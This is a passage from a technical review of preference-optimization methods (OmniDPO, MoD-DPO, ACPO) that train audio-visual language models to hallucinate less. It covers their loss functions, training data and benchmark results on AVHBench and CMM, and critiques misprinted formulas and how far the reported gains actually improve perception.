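3. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which cannot hear, receives the video, the description of the sound and the question "What do you see and hear in the video?" Its answer, "A band is singing for a music video", becomes the chosen one.
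4. The same model receives the video and question without the description. Its answer, "A band is posing silently for a photoshoot", becomes the rejected one.
5. Random noise added to the video gives one corrupted input, and random noise added to the soundtrack gives another. Each forms an input pair with the intact clip, using the chosen answer both times.

The dataset has 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos, or about 8.5 per video. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the chosen answer is "a person is explaining something" and the rejected one is "a person is singing something".

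The accuracy of the chosen answers depends on the description of the sound. Qwen2-Audio is a risky choice for describing the sound, because it rarely rejected absent sounds on HalluAudio. According to the published paper, two annotators reviewed every example and excluded the bad ones. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The earlier preprint does not describe this review but gives the same number of pairs and the same results, so the review either came before the preprint or did not affect the reported figures.

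A second concern is that each clip keeps its own soundtrack. In the band example, the chosen answer reports a sound whose source is visible, and the rejected answer denies it. A model could learn from this pair to assume that visible musicians are audible, which would be wrong for a video with a silent guitar. The pair about explaining and singing is more useful because both answers describe someone visibly using their voice, so the model needs the sound to tell which is right.

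### The three-part loss

Let $v$ and $a$ be the intact video and sound, and $v'$ and $a'$ their noisy versions. As before, $h$ is the log-ratio of an answer, now given both inputs. OmniDPO has the same answer-pair term as mDPO, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$, and separate input-pair terms for video and sound:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w \mid v,a) - h(y_w \mid v',a)]\big),$$

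$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{audio}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w \mid v,a) - h(y_w \mid v,a')]\big).$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda_V \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \lambda_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{audio}}$. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1 and both weights to 1.

To see why the sound needs its own term, suppose that training raises the log-ratio of the chosen answer, "A band is singing for a music video", to 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer to −1. Adding noise to the video lowers the chosen answer's log-ratio to 0.5. If the model identifies the singing from the picture alone, adding noise to the soundtrack instead leaves the log-ratio at 2. If it also uses the sound, the log-ratio might fall to −1.

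| Model | Answer term | Video term | Audio term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.079 |
| Uses only the picture | 0.554 | 0.621 | 0.693 | 1.868 |
| Uses picture and sound | 0.554 | 0.621 | 0.554 | 1.730 |

Only the audio term distinguishes the two trained models.

Unlike mDPO, OmniDPO has no anchor to keep the chosen answer likely. It also inherits the false-rejected problem. For example, the soundtrack may be enough to establish that "a person is explaining something" however noisy the video is, yet the video term trains the model to give that answer a lower probability when the video is noisy. Chen and colleagues reply that the input pairs mark the answer only as less certain when evidence is missing, not as wrong. That is reasonable for an answer that depends on both inputs, but not for one that the remaining input fully supports. They also do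 not report how strong the noise was, although the choice of corruption made a large difference for mDPO.

The preprint by Chen and colleagues prints the answer-pair term incorrectly. Instead of the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, it has a ratio of logarithms:

$$\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

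The difference matters because both logarithms are negative. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer from −50 to −40, the correct expression rises from 0 to 10, but the printed one falls from 1 to 0.8. Minimising the printed loss would therefore make chosen answers less likely and rejected ones more likely. The published paper has the correct expression and reports the same results, so this was probably a misprint and not an error in the training code.

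### Results on AVHBench

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiniCPM-o 2.6 on eight H100 processors and compared OmniDPO with text-only DPO, which uses only the answer pairs. Other groups have since retested the method, but the results here come from Chen and colleagues.

Accuracy depends both on how well a model can tell whether something is present and on how readily it answers yes. A measure from signal detection theory, d′, helps to separate the two:

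$$d' = z(\text{perception accuracy}) + z(\text{hallucination resistance}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. If a model only becomes less ready to answer yes, its perception accuracy falls, its hallucination resistance rises and d′ stays about the same. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, with the last two columns calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

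| Questions about | Training | Accuracy | Perception accuracy | Hallucination resistance | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible things | None | 74.1% | 88.6% | 59.7% | 1.45 |
| Visible things | Text-only DPO | 71.7% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 1.22 |
| Visible things | OmniDPO | 84.4% | 78.7% | 90.1% | 2.09 |
| Sounds | None | 67.6% | 98.8% | 36.4% | 1.90 |
| Sounds | Text-only DPO | 68.7% | 94.0% | 43.4% | 1.39 |
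| Sounds | OmniDPO | 77.5% | 94.9% | 60.1% | 1.89 |

OmniDPO raised accuracy by about ten points both on questions about visible things and on questions about sounds. The share of yes answers fell from 64.4% to 44.3% for visible things and from 81.2% to 67.4% for sounds. For visible things, d′ also rose clearly, which means the model got better at telling present objects from absent ones, although it now missed about a fifth of those present.

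For sounds, d′ did not change. The gain in accuracy is about what we would expect if the model had only become less ready to answer yes. That is useful, because the original model answered yes for almost two thirds of the silent objects, but it is not evidence that the model detects sounds better. The calculation is approximate because it assumes normally distributed evidence and because the original model's 98.8% hit rate is based on only about 14 missed sounds.

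The gains were smaller for MiniCPM-o, which started with much less yes bias. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.9% on visible things and from 72.8% to 76.7% on sounds. Perception accuracy and hallucination resistance both improved in each case, so greater caution cannot explain these gains. Text-only DPO alone reached 76.1% and 74.7%, which is more than half of the gain on visible things and about half of the gain on sounds.

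OmniDPO's training data contain open descriptions of MSR-VTT clips, while AVHBench consists of yes-or-no questions about clips from other collections. OmniDPO's gains on AVHBench therefore cannot come from practice with the test's format, unlike those Kim and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning on AVHBench-style questions.

### Results on CMM and other tests

Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Omni's perception accuracy on CMM rose from 91.7% to 93.3%, and its hallucination resistance from 70.2% to 74.7%. But the six categories average 70.8% before training, so the gain in resistance is about 4 points rather than 4.5. MiniCPM-o's hallucination resistance rose from 63.9% to 68.8%.

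Text-only DPO had already raised Qwen2.5-Omni's resistance to 73.3%, so most of the gain on CMM came from the answer pairs, which contributed little on AVHBench. On the 200 visual dominance questions, text-only DPO even did slightly better than OmniDPO, with 66.0% against 63.5%, a difference of five answers. The score before training was 56.5%.

Chen and colleagues write that OmniDPO improves every category, but results in the weakest one, audio dominance, hardly changed. In these questions, a sound suggests something that is not visible. Qwen2.5-Omni's resistance rose from 39.5% to 41.5%, while MiniCPM-o's fell from 34.5% to 32.5%. This seems inconsistent with the AVHBench results, where Qwen2.5-Omni improved most on questions of this kind.

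Training did not seem to harm general abilities. Across MMAU, the test of audio understanding, and MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, average scores rose by 2.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.6% for MiniCPM-o. But weak perception remained a problem. In one CMM clip with roads that look much like rivers, the trained model still reported two rivers.

### Training on one modality at a time

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Omni with only the video term or only the audio term. The table shows accuracy on AVHBench and hallucination resistance on CMM's three co-occurrence categories.

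| Training | AVHBench, visible things | AVHBench, sounds | CMM, visual-language | CMM, audio-language | CMM, visual-audio-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 67.6% | 86.5% | 78.0% | 90.5% |
| Video term only | 82.4% | 66.3% | 88.5% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Audio term only | 80.9% | 76.7% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 93.5% |
| Full OmniDPO | 84.4% | 77.5% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 94.5% |

The audio term alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement on sounds. But the published scores again imply a d′ of about 1.9 for both partly trained models on these questions, the same as before training. Changing the loss seems to have altered how often the model answered yes when asked about a sound, without changing its ability to detect whether the sound was there.

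The audio term also raised accuracy on visible things by almost seven points. This is surprising, because noise in the soundtrack doesn't remove any visual evidence, and one might expect a model trained to rely more on sound to make more audio-driven errors.

Using the video term alone lowered hallucination resistance by 15 points on the audio-language questions and by more than 24 on those involving all three modalities. The audio-language clips have no picture, so a distracting image cannot explain the 15-point drop. The video term rewards the model for depending on the picture and does nothing to preserve its use of sound. With all three terms, both scores ended above their starting values.

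## Training a model to ignore the irrelevant input

OmniDPO trains a model to be less confident in an answer when either the picture or the sound is noisy, even if the question concerns only one of them. The model therefore learns to rely partly on the soundtrack even when asked whether a dog is visible, so barking can make it report a dog that isn't in the picture.

MoD-DPO ("MoD" stands for "modality-decoupled") tries to remove the model's dependence on the irrelevant input. Chaubey and colleagues at the University of Southern California released it in March 2026 and published it at the CVPR conference. An answer about the picture should stay the same when the sound is corrupted and change when the picture is corrupted. For an answer about the sound, the roles are reversed.

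### The objective

As before, $v$ and $a$ are the intact video and sound, and $v'$ and $a'$ are their corrupted versions. For a question about the picture, MoD-DPO adds two terms to the objective behind ordinary DPO:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid v,a)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid v,a)\big) - \beta_{\text{inv}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid v,a)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid v,a')\big) + \beta_{\text{sens}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid v,a)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid v',a)\big).$$

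The invariance term, with weight $\beta_{\text{inv}}$, penalises the model if corrupting the sound changes its answers. The sensitivity term, with weight $\beta_{\text{sens}}$, rewards the model if corrupting the picture changes its answers.

Chaubey and colleagues hold the predictions on corrupted inputs, $\pi(\cdot \mid v,a')$ and $\pi(\cdot \mid v',a)$, fixed within each training step. If these predictions changed together with the prediction on the intact input, the problem would no longer have the simple solution that DPO relies on. Fixing them also saves computation, because the training step needs no gradients for them. Finally, it prevents the model from scoring well by answering absurdly whenever a picture is noisy. This could happen if training changed both predictions, because the sensitivity term grows without limit as the model's usual answer becomes improbable for the corrupted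 picture.

With those predictions fixed, one can set the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero and solve for the best model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid v,a) \;\propto\; e^{r(y)/\tau}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,a)^{\beta/\tau}\;\pi(y \mid v,a')^{\beta_{\text{inv}}/\tau}\;\pi(y \mid v',a)^{-\beta_{\text{sens}}/\tau}, \qquad \tau = \beta + \beta_{\text{inv}} - \beta_{\text{sens}}.$$

The best model gives more probability to answers that remain likely without the sound and less to those that remain likely without the picture. This model maximises the objective only if τ is positive, which limits how strong the sensitivity term can be. Chaubey and colleagues use β = 0.1, $\beta_{\text{inv}}$ = 0.02 and $\beta_{\text{sens}}$ = 0.05, so τ is 0.07.

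Suppose a clip shows an empty beach while a dog barks on the soundtrack, and the question is whether a dog is visible. Because of the barking, the untrained model gives "no" a probability of only 27%. Corrupting the sound raises this to 88%, while corrupting the picture, which leaves only the barking, lowers it to 12%. Even with equal rewards for both answers, the formula would raise the probability of "no" for the intact clip from 27% to 64%. If neither corruption had changed the model's prediction, the probability would have stayed at 27%.

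### The loss

The remaining steps follow the derivation of DPO. Solving for the reward and taking the difference between two answers makes the normalising constant cancel. Write $D$ for the logarithm of how many times more probable the chosen answer is than the rejected one:

$$D(v,a) = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid v,a)}{\pi(y_l \mid v,a)}.$$

The loss for a question about the picture is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MoD}} = -\log\sigma\big(\tau D(v,a) - \beta D_{\text{ref}}(v,a) - \beta_{\text{inv}} D(v,a') + \beta_{\text{sens}} D(v',a)\big).$$

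For a question about sound, the roles of the corrupted inputs are reversed. Unlike the input-pair terms of mDPO and OmniDPO, the whole formula compares two answers to the same question, so it follows from the Bradley–Terry model without further assumptions.

The first version of the paper gives τ as the sum of all three weights, which would be 0.17. Chaubey and colleagues correct the sign in the published supplement. The results are the same in both versions, so the error was probably a misprint. But in code that used the wrong τ, the loss would count a preference the untrained model already had as one learned in training.

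The last three terms inside σ are fixed within each step, so only $D(v,a)$ contributes to the gradient. For any single pair, the gradient points in the same direction as in ordinary DPO, and the new terms affect only its size. Suppose training has raised $D(v,a)$ from 0 to 20 for two pairs, and corrupting the sound doesn't change $D$ for either. For the first pair, corrupting the picture doesn't change $D$ either, so the model doesn't need the picture to answer. The margin is 2.0, and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. For the second pair, corrupting the picture brings $D$ back to 0. The margin is 1.0 and the weight is 0.27.

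MoD-DPO thus gives more weight in training to answers that depend on the right input. But no part of the loss directly changes the model's output for a corrupted clip, so Chaubey and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe it as "enforcing" invariance. The loss also quickly reduces a pair's weight if the model gives the right answer without using the picture, even though the model may still need to learn to use it.

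Some questions require both inputs, such as whether a voice belongs to the person on screen. For these questions, the supplement describes an optional loss that drops the invariance term and corrupts picture and sound together. A question about one input can also benefit from the other; for example, seeing a speaker's lips helps to make out words in a noisy room. Chaubey and colleagues leave it to future work to keep such useful interactions while suppressing the harmful ones.

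### The preference pairs

The dataset has 18,112 preference pairs from 10,854 videos, about twice as many pairs as OmniDPO's and ten times as many videos. The clips come from MSR-VTT and the validation sets of VALOR and AudioCaps. Chaubey and colleagues made the pairs in three stages:

1. They separated picture and sound. GPT-4o described one frame per second of the video, an image-tagging model listed visible things, and Audio Flamingo 3 described the sound.
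2. As for AVHBench, a GPT model sorted things by whether they were visible and audible, and templates turned the lists into yes-or-no questions. Other examples simply asked for a description of only the sound or only the picture.
3. GPT-4o wrote a chosen answer from the correct modality and a rejected answer with false details borrowed from the other one.

In one clip, a dog pants and a chair is in view, and the question is whether the chair is making sound. The chosen answer says no and identifies the panting. The rejected answer says yes and adds that the dog "can be seen barking on the noisy chair". For descriptions, GPT-4o is instructed to use the same tone and style in the chosen and rejected versions, which makes it harder for a model to lower the loss by learning a writing style.

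In most cases, Chaubey and colleagues also combined the picture from one file with the sound from another, and they report that this improved the results. A model that guesses what is visible from the soundtrack is usually right about an ordinary clip but wrong about a mismatched one, so the preference pair penalises the guess. OmniDPO's own dataset had no such examples because every clip kept its own soundtrack.

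The description of the sound is the least reliable part of the method. On HalluAudio, Audio Flamingo 3 missed most of the sounds that were present. If it misses the creak of a visible door, GPT-4o will list the door as silent, and the chosen answer will deny a real sound. GPT-4o's final check can't catch this error because it compares the answer with the same faulty description. The sorting can also go wrong. One worked example in GPT-4o's instructions lists a man as out of view even though "man" is among the visual tags.

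### Results on AVHBench

Chaubey and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiniCPM-o 2.6 with MoD-DPO, plain DPO and the OmniDPO loss. They used their own preference pairs each time, so the comparison is between losses, not datasets. They made four passes over the data with the rival methods but only one with MoD-DPO, because each of its steps takes more computation. The table also includes MoD-DPO++, which adds a penalty for relying on the language prior. The paper calls perception accuracy "precision" and hallucination resistance "recall", and d′ is calculated from these two values.

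| Questions about | Training | Accuracy | Perception accuracy | Hallucination resistance | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible things | None | 84.2% | 76.8% | 91.6% | 2.11 |
| Visible things | Plain DPO | 84.4% | 75.4% | 93.3% | 2.19 |
| Visible things | OmniDPO | 85.3% | 75.6% | 95.1% | 2.34 |
| Visible things | MoD-DPO++ | 88.2% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 2.38 |
| Sounds | None | 77.4% | 94.9% | 59.8% | 1.89 |
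| Sounds | Plain DPO | 79.7% | 93.5% | 65.9% | 1.92 |
| Sounds | OmniDPO | 80.8% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 1.78 |
| Sounds | MoD-DPO++ | 83.4% | 93.8% | 73.0% | 2.15 |
| Matching | None | 54.7% | 9.8% | 99.6% | 1.34 |
| Matching | Plain DPO | 59.3% | 19.8% | 98.9% | 1.45 |
| Matching | OmniDPO | 61.5% | 23.9% | 99.1% | 1.67 |
| Matching | MoD-DPO++ | 69.7% | 43.3% | 96.0% | 1.59 |

The results for sounds are the most convincing. OmniDPO only made the model less likely to answer yes, as it had in Chen and colleagues' own experiments. MoD-DPO++ raised hallucination resistance by 13 points and lowered perception accuracy by only one point, so the model got better at telling silent objects from those making a sound. It still reported sounds from about a quarter of the silent objects.

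For visible things, MoD-DPO++ did better than OmniDPO mostly because its yes and no answers were better balanced. The two methods have nearly the same d′, but the OmniDPO model answered "no" too often and missed about a quarter of the visible things, while the MoD-DPO++ model missed about a seventh. The MoD-DPO++ model's hallucination resistance was slightly lower than the untrained model's, so on these questions the training improved perception without reducing hallucination.

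The largest gain, 15 points, was on matching. The untrained model said that picture and sound did not match for nearly every clip, including nine out of ten clips with their original soundtracks. After training, it said that 43% of the clips with original soundtracks matched. Most of the gain therefore came from a greater tendency to answer yes, and OmniDPO has a slightly higher d′. This comparison is rough, since the untrained model's hallucination resistance score is based on only about four errors. None of the training questions asked about matching, so the model had not practised this task, but the training questions about visible things and sounds use the same templates as AVHBench.

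MiniCPM-o's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 87.3% on visible things, from 74.5% to 79.5% on sounds and from 54.3% to 60.7% on matching. Perception accuracy and hallucination resistance both rose on all three tasks, so answering yes more or less often cannot explain these gains. For plain DPO on sounds, the paper lists an accuracy of 78.9%, close to MoD-DPO's 79.0%. But the perception accuracy and hallucination resistance listed beside it average 75.9%, which is probably the correct figure.

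Before training, the scores on visible things and sounds are also about ten points higher than those Chen and colleagues measured for the same version of Qwen2.5-Omni. The model was too ready to report visible things in their tests but too reluctant here. The gains reported for the two methods in their original papers are therefore not comparable.

### Results on CMM and general tests

MoD-DPO++ raised Qwen2.5-Omni's perception accuracy on CMM from 86.4% to 89.2% and its hallucination resistance from 84.6% to 87.2%. OmniDPO changed each score by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. MoD-DPO++ also outscored two forms of contrastive decoding.

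The clearest gain was on visual dominance, the category in which a model reports hearing things because they are in view. Hallucination resistance in this category was 67.7% before training, 63.5% after plain DPO, 69.9% after OmniDPO and 75.1% after MoD-DPO++. Perception accuracy also rose, from 87.8% to 91.3%. Resistance on audio dominance rose less, from 80.7% to 84.3%.

Chaubey and colleagues report that general abilities improved too. DailyOmni tests joint understanding of picture and sound, MVBench tests video, and MMAU tests audio. The table gives Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy.

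| Training | DailyOmni | MVBench | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 69.6% | 64.6% |
| Plain DPO | 51.4% | 68.2% | 65.2% |
| OmniDPO | 50.1% | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| MoD-DPO | 53.0% | 71.0% | 65.8% |
| MoD-DPO++ | 53.8% | 71.0% | 66.3% |

Chaubey and colleagues take this as a sign that reducing hallucination also helps general understanding. However, most of the improvement on DailyOmni came from the training data, since plain DPO gave about four of the 6.5 points. MiniCPM-o shows a similar split, scoring 30.5% before training, 34.1% with plain DPO and 36.6% with MoD-DPO++. On MVBench, the loss function seems to matter for Qwen2.5-Omni, because plain DPO and OmniDPO both lowered its score.

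### Which parts of the method matter

Chaubey and colleagues removed parts of the loss and compared Qwen2.5-Omni's average accuracy over the three AVHBench tasks. It was 79.7% with both the invariance and sensitivity terms, and 76% to 77% with either alone. The untrained model averaged 72.1%, a figure their table appears to present as the result for DPO with neither term. Plain DPO averages 74.5%, so the two terms together added about five points, not almost eight. The matching task, which has a third of the weight in the average, supplied about 60% of the full method's gain. The ablations may therefore partly measure how readily the model says that picture and sound match.

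When the rejected answers were completely irrelevant instead of taken from the wrong modality, the average fell from 80.4% to 77.9%. The type of corruption had a larger effect. Diffusion noise is added in many small steps, so more steps leave less of the original.

| Corrupted input | AVHBench average | CMM perception accuracy | CMM hallucination resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 77.0% | 87.0% | 86.1% |
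| Random noise | 79.9% | 88.8% | 87.3% |
| Picture or sound from another clip | 79.0% | 88.4% | 86.3% |
| Diffusion noise, 10 steps | 72.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |
| Diffusion noise, 50 steps | 76.9% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| Diffusion noise, 500 steps | 80.4% | 89.2% | 87.2% |

The poor result with ten steps follows from the formula. If the corrupted clip looks and sounds like the original, the model's predictions on both are the same, so the new terms cancel out and the margin is the same as in plain DPO. Training is then one pass of something close to ordinary DPO, which barely changed the model. Random noise, which OmniDPO also uses, did almost as well as the best setting, so MoD-DPO's lead does not come from a better type of corruption.

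Chaubey and colleagues chose the strengths of the terms by trying different values, and they plot how each value affects benchmark scores. If they chose the values from those plots, the final scores are somewhat too favourable, because they tuned and tested on the same questions.

### The penalty against the language prior

MoD-DPO++ includes a term meant to stop the model from giving answers just because they sound likely. *AVERE* (Chaubey, Pang and colleagues, 2026) had already used such a term to train a model to recognise emotions from video with sound. A model that judges a person to be sad may report tears even when none are visible, because sadness and tears go together in text. In their slides, Chaubey and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on answers that are highly probable from the text prompt alone.

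The term in MoD-DPO++ cannot work as printed. It uses probabilities from a frozen model and stands outside the log-sigmoid, so training cannot change its value. Its gradient is zero, and the model would learn exactly what it learns from MoD-DPO.

The term can have an effect if it belongs inside the sigmoid, but the direction depends on its sign. Let $T$ be the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's under the frozen model, given only the question. Putting the penalty in the objective, as $-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \text{question})]$, and solving as before adds $+\gamma T$ to the margin. The sensitivity term has the same sign, which makes sense because the question alone is an input with both picture and sound removed. Subtracting the penalty directly from the reward inside the loss instead adds $-\gamma T$ to the margin.

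Suppose a clip has no siren, but "Yes, a siren is wailing" is 20 times as probable as "No, there is no siren" given the question alone. Then $T$ is about −3, and with the paper's value of γ = 0.05, the term changes the margin by 0.15. With the plus sign, the margin falls, so to reach the same loss the model has to make the correct answer about 8.5 times more probable relative to the false one than it would without the term. With the minus sign, the margin rises and the model reaches the same loss at a ratio about 8.5 times smaller, so the term would help preserve the language prior in cases where it is misleading.

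The published supplement derives the main loss but not this term, and the project page has no link to code, so it is unclear which version Chaubey and colleagues ran. The results suggest that the term had a small effect. Adding it to the full MoD-DPO loss raised Qwen2.5-Omni's AVHBench average from 79.7% to 80.4% and its hallucination resistance on CMM from 86.2% to 87.2%, a gain of about 12 questions. Accuracy rose on all three AVHBench tasks for both models. On OmniDialog, a test of multi-turn conversations, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 83.9% before training, 84.0% with MoD-DPO and 85.9% with MoD-DPO++. These differences would be somewhat surprising if the term had no gradient, but variation between training runs could explain some of them.

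The model trained with the penalty but without the invariance and sensitivity terms averaged 73.9% on AVHBench, slightly below plain DPO's 74.5%. Its hallucination resistance on CMM was higher, at 86.3% against 84.6%. Plain DPO also used more passes over the data, so neither difference can be attributed to the penalty alone.

CMM's language dominance questions test the penalty most directly, and Chaubey and colleagues write that it helped much more there than elsewhere. For MiniCPM-o, perception accuracy and hallucination resistance on these questions each rose by 1.4 points over MoD-DPO. This was the largest combined gain of any category, although resistance rose slightly more on the audio-language questions, by 1.5 points. For Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy and resistance on language dominance rose by 1.0 and 0.7 points, while resistance on the audio-language questions rose by 2.6. Compared with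 the original Qwen2.5-Omni, the full method improved the two language dominance scores by only 0.7 and 0.6 points, about one question each.

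## Training on clips with swapped soundtracks

Adding noise to a soundtrack weakens the evidence but does not change which answer it supports. If a clip shows a police car with its siren on, the picture and what remains of the sound still point to a siren after noise is added, so a model that guesses the siren from the car is still right. Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) raise this objection to OmniDPO's noise pairs in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, and argue that reducing video-driven audio hallucination requires clips in which picture and sound disagree.

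The objection clearly applies to OmniDPO's answer pairs, which use only intact clips. It applies less directly to the audio input pairs, which a model cannot satisfy by ignoring the sound. But as with mDPO's small crops, the model can lower the loss on those pairs just by becoming less confident whenever the input is damaged. Using a clean soundtrack from another clip removes that shortcut but creates a new one, because the model can become less confident whenever the picture and sound don't match.

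Chaubey and colleagues had already used mismatched clips for most of MoD-DPO's pairs. Baid and colleagues made such clips central to Audio-Contrastive Preference Optimization (ACPO), which they released in April 2026 and published at the ECCV conference.

### How ACPO makes its pairs

ACPO starts with 5,000 captioned clips from VALOR. The captions describe both sights and sounds, so GPT-5 splits each into a visual caption and an audio caption. For a clip of a man chopping wood, these might be "A man in a red shirt swings an axe" and "An axe thuds into wood". Baid and colleagues then replace the soundtrack with one from another clip, in which, say, a woman speaks and a cat meows.

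An answer pair combines the swapped clip with the instruction to describe the sound. The chosen answer is "A woman speaks and a cat meows", and the rejected answer is "A man in a red shirt swings an axe". An input pair uses the original, unsplit caption of the first clip and trains the model to give the caption a higher probability with the original soundtrack than with the swapped one.

Let $v_A$ and $a_A$ be the picture and sound of the first clip and $a_B$ the sound of the second. Let $y_A$ be the full caption of the first clip, $y_A^{\text{seen}}$ its visual part, and $y_B^{\text{heard}}$ the audible part of the second clip's caption. With $h$ again as the log-ratio, the losses are

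$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_B^{\text{heard}} \mid v_A,a_B) - h(y_A^{\text{seen}} \mid v_A,a_B)]\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{input}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_A \mid v_A,a_A) - h(y_A \mid v_A,a_B)]\big).$$

In the answer pair, one sentence is about sounds and the other about sights, so a model could learn to prefer sentences about sounds without listening. The rejected answer also leaves out the hallucination that matters most here, a report of the axe's thud. The input pair has a version of the false-rejected problem, because the model learns to give the whole caption a lower probability after the swap, including the part about the man swinging an axe, which is still true.

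The second weakness may explain one of Baid and colleagues' results. When they trained with input pairs alone, accuracy on questions about visible things fell below that of the untrained model, which they describe as overcorrection towards sound. Adding the other pairs avoided the problem.

About 60% of ACPO's training examples are the new pairs, and the rest are noise pairs and text-only pairs of the kind OmniDPO uses.

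### What ACPO improved

Baid and colleagues mainly tested Video-LLaMA2, training only the projection layer that connects its audio encoder to the language model. They did the same for the rival methods. The table shows results on AVHBench's questions about sounds, with hallucination resistance and d′ calculated from the published accuracy and recall. The last column gives hallucination resistance on CMM's visual dominance questions.

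| Training | Accuracy | Perception accuracy | Hallucination resistance | d′ | CMM, visual dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 88.5% | 59.5% | 1.44 | 64.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.2% | 83.5% | 68.9% | 1.47 | 71.5% |
| Plain DPO | 76.0% | 88.9% | 63.1% | 1.56 | 72.0% |
| OmniDPO | 78.4% | 81.6% | 75.2% | 1.58 | 77.5% |
| ACPO | 79.9% | 82.8% | 77.0% | 1.69 | 82.0% |

ACPO made the model less likely to answer yes and somewhat better at telling which sounds were present. It leads OmniDPO on AVHBench by only 1.5 points, or about 34 questions, so OmniDPO's noise pairs had already produced most of the gain despite the objection to them.

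Accuracy on CMM's audio-language questions, which have no picture, was 85.5% both before and after training. So the model became better at resisting a misleading picture, as intended, but not at recognising sounds on their own.

The captions improved more. Baid and colleagues took 400 clips from AVHBench, made a swapped version of each, and prompted the models to describe only the sound or only the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference captions. For descriptions of the sound, ACPO raised CIDEr from 27.9 to 43.6 on the original clips and from 13.1 to 30.6 on the swapped ones. OmniDPO reached 33.0 and 18.9. One swapped clip shows frogs, but its soundtrack is of a woman speaking and a cat meowing. The captions from the untrained model and all three rival methods mentioned a croaking frog, and only the caption from ACPO's model mentioned the cat.

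These scores probably overstate the improvement in listening. ACPO's training included the same task of describing only the sound, with short captions as the chosen answers, and CIDEr gives higher scores to captions worded like the reference captions.

Descriptions of the picture became slightly worse. METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference, fell from 22.7 to 20.4 on the original clips and from 23.2 to 20.2 on the swapped ones, while CIDEr hardly changed. Resistance on CMM's audio dominance questions also fell, from 84.5% to 82.0%. Baid and colleagues argue that a model that ignores sound cannot be misled by it, so some loss of resistance is to be expected when a model learns to use sound.

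In an ablation by Baid and colleagues, removing either kind of new pair lowered accuracy only slightly, from 79.9% with the full method to 79.1% without the answer pairs and 79.3% without the input pairs. These differences of 14 to 18 questions are too small to show which kind matters more.

### Two other models

Baid and colleagues also applied ACPO to video-SALMONN 2 and Qwen2.5-Omni. For these models, they used LoRA as well, which trains small matrices added to the language model. Accuracy on questions about sounds rose from 63.2% to 68.8% for video-SALMONN 2 and from 66.7% to 69.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni. They conclude that ACPO reduces audio hallucination in both models.

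For video-SALMONN 2, the perception accuracy and hallucination resistance implied by the published accuracy and F1 scores suggest otherwise:

| Model | Perception accuracy, before | after | Hallucination resistance, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| video-SALMONN 2 | 43% | 79% | 83% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 98% | 35% | 40% |

After training, video-SALMONN 2 was better overall and detected far more of the real sounds, but it also reported many more sounds that were absent. Qwen2.5-Omni hallucinated less after training, though it still reported sounds from about 60% of the silent objects.

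### Ordinary fine-tuning on swapped clips

Baid and colleagues fine-tuned Video-LLaMA2 on captions of swapped clips without preference pairs, to check whether the clips alone could produce ACPO's gains. Accuracy on questions about sounds stayed at 74.0%, and accuracy on questions about visible things fell from 77.2% to 64.3%. They conclude that the gains come from ACPO's preference loss.

An earlier experiment shows that this conclusion is too general. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on 1,207 ordinary clips and ten swapped versions of each, 13,277 in all. The model had to name either what it saw or what it heard, and the correct answer depended on which. They trained it without rejected answers. On AVHBench, which they did not train on, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 79.9% on questions about sounds and from 80.7% to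 85.3% on questions about visible things. Accuracy on matching stayed at 49.6%, about the same as guessing.

The trained model also guessed one input from the other less often. When Chen, Chakka and colleagues silenced the soundtracks and asked what the sound was, the share of answers that named the original sound fell from 54.4% to 16.2%. This is an improvement because a silent clip contains no evidence of its original sound.

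The two experiments differ in the model, the trained layers and the form of the answers, so it is unclear why one succeeded and the other failed. One plausible reason is that Chen, Chakka and colleagues asked about both picture and sound, so the model had to use the question to decide which input to follow.

### The Shortcut Index

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, directly measure which input an answer came from, which an accuracy score does not show. They take two examples with the same question but different answers and pair each image with each sound, giving four combinations.

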